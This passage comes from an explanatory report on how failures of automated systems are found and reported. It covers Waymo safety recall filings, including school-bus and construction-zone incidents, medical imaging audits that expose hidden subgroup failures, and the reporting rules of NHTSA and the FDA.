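This works like an AND gate in a fault tree, with inputs from the map, the perception software, the planner and the scene. Engineers could search their maps for every place that meets the first condition, and Waymo corrected both the map and the software. The second condition is less helpful because the filing does not explain why the pole's score was low. By comparison, the mandatory crash report on the same collision, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, describes an event in which the front of a car touched a pole on the right side of an alley.

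Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a triggering condition that few analysts would have listed. The software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rear axle was steered to one side, so that it travelled at an angle rather than directly behind the tow truck. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Such encounters may be "exceptionally rare", as Waymo called them, but the second collision shows that one rare object can cause the same failure in every car that runs the same software.

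At the other extreme, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with gates and chains to how the software detected the object or how it responded, which covers almost any failure. The filing lists 16 collisions over two years. NHTSA had begun an investigation a year earlier, in *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), with 22 incident reports, and Waymo was already working on improvements by then.

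In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The perception software had detected the water in the incident that led to the recall, so better detection alone would not have helped. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. These failures need different remedies, but the filing does not identify which events involved which failure.

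The table shows how long Waymo took to decide on a recall after the first event in each filing. The school-bus case follows.

| Failure | First event listed | Decision to recall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicle at an angle | 11 December 2023 | 58 days later | New software |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 15 days later | New software and map |
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | About 29 months later | New software |
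| Stopped school bus | 22 September 2025 | 71 days later | New software |
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 4 days later | Restricted operation, final remedy pending |
| Motorway construction zone | 11 April 2026 | 58 days later | New software and operating procedures |

The decision is a legal step, and Waymo had often changed the software before taking it. In all six filings, the cause field is blank or marked "not reported".

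### When the fix does not end the failures

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars stopped but sometimes set off again too early. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it then sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus. A component-by-component failure table tends to miss this kind of interaction because neither the feature nor the change was dangerous alone.

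Waymo installed a correction by 17 November 2025, but the failures continued. The evidence came mostly from outside the company. Education Week (2026) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by January 2026, using cameras on its buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo deployed the correction.

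A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A list of violations would group this event with the earlier ones, although changing the prediction software could not have prevented it. The bus cameras established how often the failure occurred, but separating the causes required records from the car and the remote centre. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

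Something similar happened with construction zones. Waymo finished updating its cars in late June 2026 and returned them to motorways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its motorways, Waymo withdrew them from motorways nationwide, and in November it recalled all 4,488 vehicles, still without a final remedy. The new incidents may have involved different conditions from those in the spring, but the earlier wording was too broad for an outsider to tell.

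The second November recall covers a narrower condition. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Like the Uber and Cruise crashes, it began with a person the car had already detected. Claims Journal reported that Waymo completed the update by 6 November, before filing the recall.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

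Medical researchers more often start with a large set of labelled images than with one accident. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) showed how good average performance can hide a dangerous weakness. Its best-known example is a network that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a drain, and most of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" showed a drain.

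The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network did worse on patients without a drain, who need it more because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. "Collapsed lung with no drain" is a triggering condition that radiologists can recognise and hospitals can count.

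Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can define them in advance and label them, reviewers can look for patterns among the errors, or software can cluster the images. These methods have the same strengths and weaknesses as the equivalent methods for driving data.

*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) combines these searches with FMEA. Auditors describe the clinical task, map the parts of the system that could contribute to an error, and anticipate what each error would do to a patient. They then test the system by examining its errors, measuring its performance in subgroups and trying deliberately difficult inputs.

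*Validation and Algorithmic Audit of a Deep Learning System for the Detection of Proximal Femoral Fractures* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports such an audit of a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays, trained on images from a hospital in Adelaide, Australia. On 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without, the network reached an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On images from Stanford in California, its AUC was 0.980 (95 percent confidence interval 0.931 to 1.000).

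The evaluation found two obstacles to using the network, despite these figures, which would normally support its use. The network made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which changes their shape and structure. The threshold for reporting a fracture also gave quite different results at Stanford. The AUC could not show this because it depends only on how the network ranks the images. A network can rank almost every fracture above every healthy hip and still miss many fractures if all its scores are lower at the new hospital.

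The remedies therefore differ. A hospital can reset the threshold with local images before it uses the network, and send patients with known bone disease straight to a radiologist. Because the audit took place before clinical use, the researchers found these conditions without waiting for a patient to be harmed, but they could not observe whether doctors would have caught the network's mistakes.

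### What the reporting rules ask for

US rules require reports about both kinds of system, but different events trigger the reports. Since 2021, a NHTSA standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports must describe the crash and its circumstances, but they don't have to include a causal analysis. One such report led NHTSA to open the investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The order does not cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without crashing, and NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, began with a media report. The recall form has a field for the cause, but Waymo's filings show that the field does little to guarantee a causal analysis.

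The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, and they must investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The written requirement is stronger than the one for crashes, but it works only if someone recognises the event. A collision with a pole is obvious, whereas a doctor who accepts a network's mistaken "no fracture" may never learn that it was wrong, or may blame her own reading of the X-ray.

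The reports that are filed often contain too little information to analyse. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, and could not tell for another 148 from the information given. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting system is not sufficient to assess their safety. The system's categories suit a broken part better than a model that has become less accurate because the patients have changed.

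Vehicle records therefore support different conclusions from medical ones. The logs from the Tempe crash let investigators follow one failure through the classifier, tracker and planner, and let Uber replay it with new software. Investigators could not tell from one crash how often the same failure would recur. The Adelaide researchers could measure error rates for whole groups of patients, but they had no record of a doctor acting on a wrong answer.

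Most of these accounts omit exposure, though somebody could often supply it. A hospital can count its patients with Paget's disease. Waymo could search its recordings for vehicles being towed at an angle and publish the number behind "exceptionally rare", but outsiders do not have those recordings.
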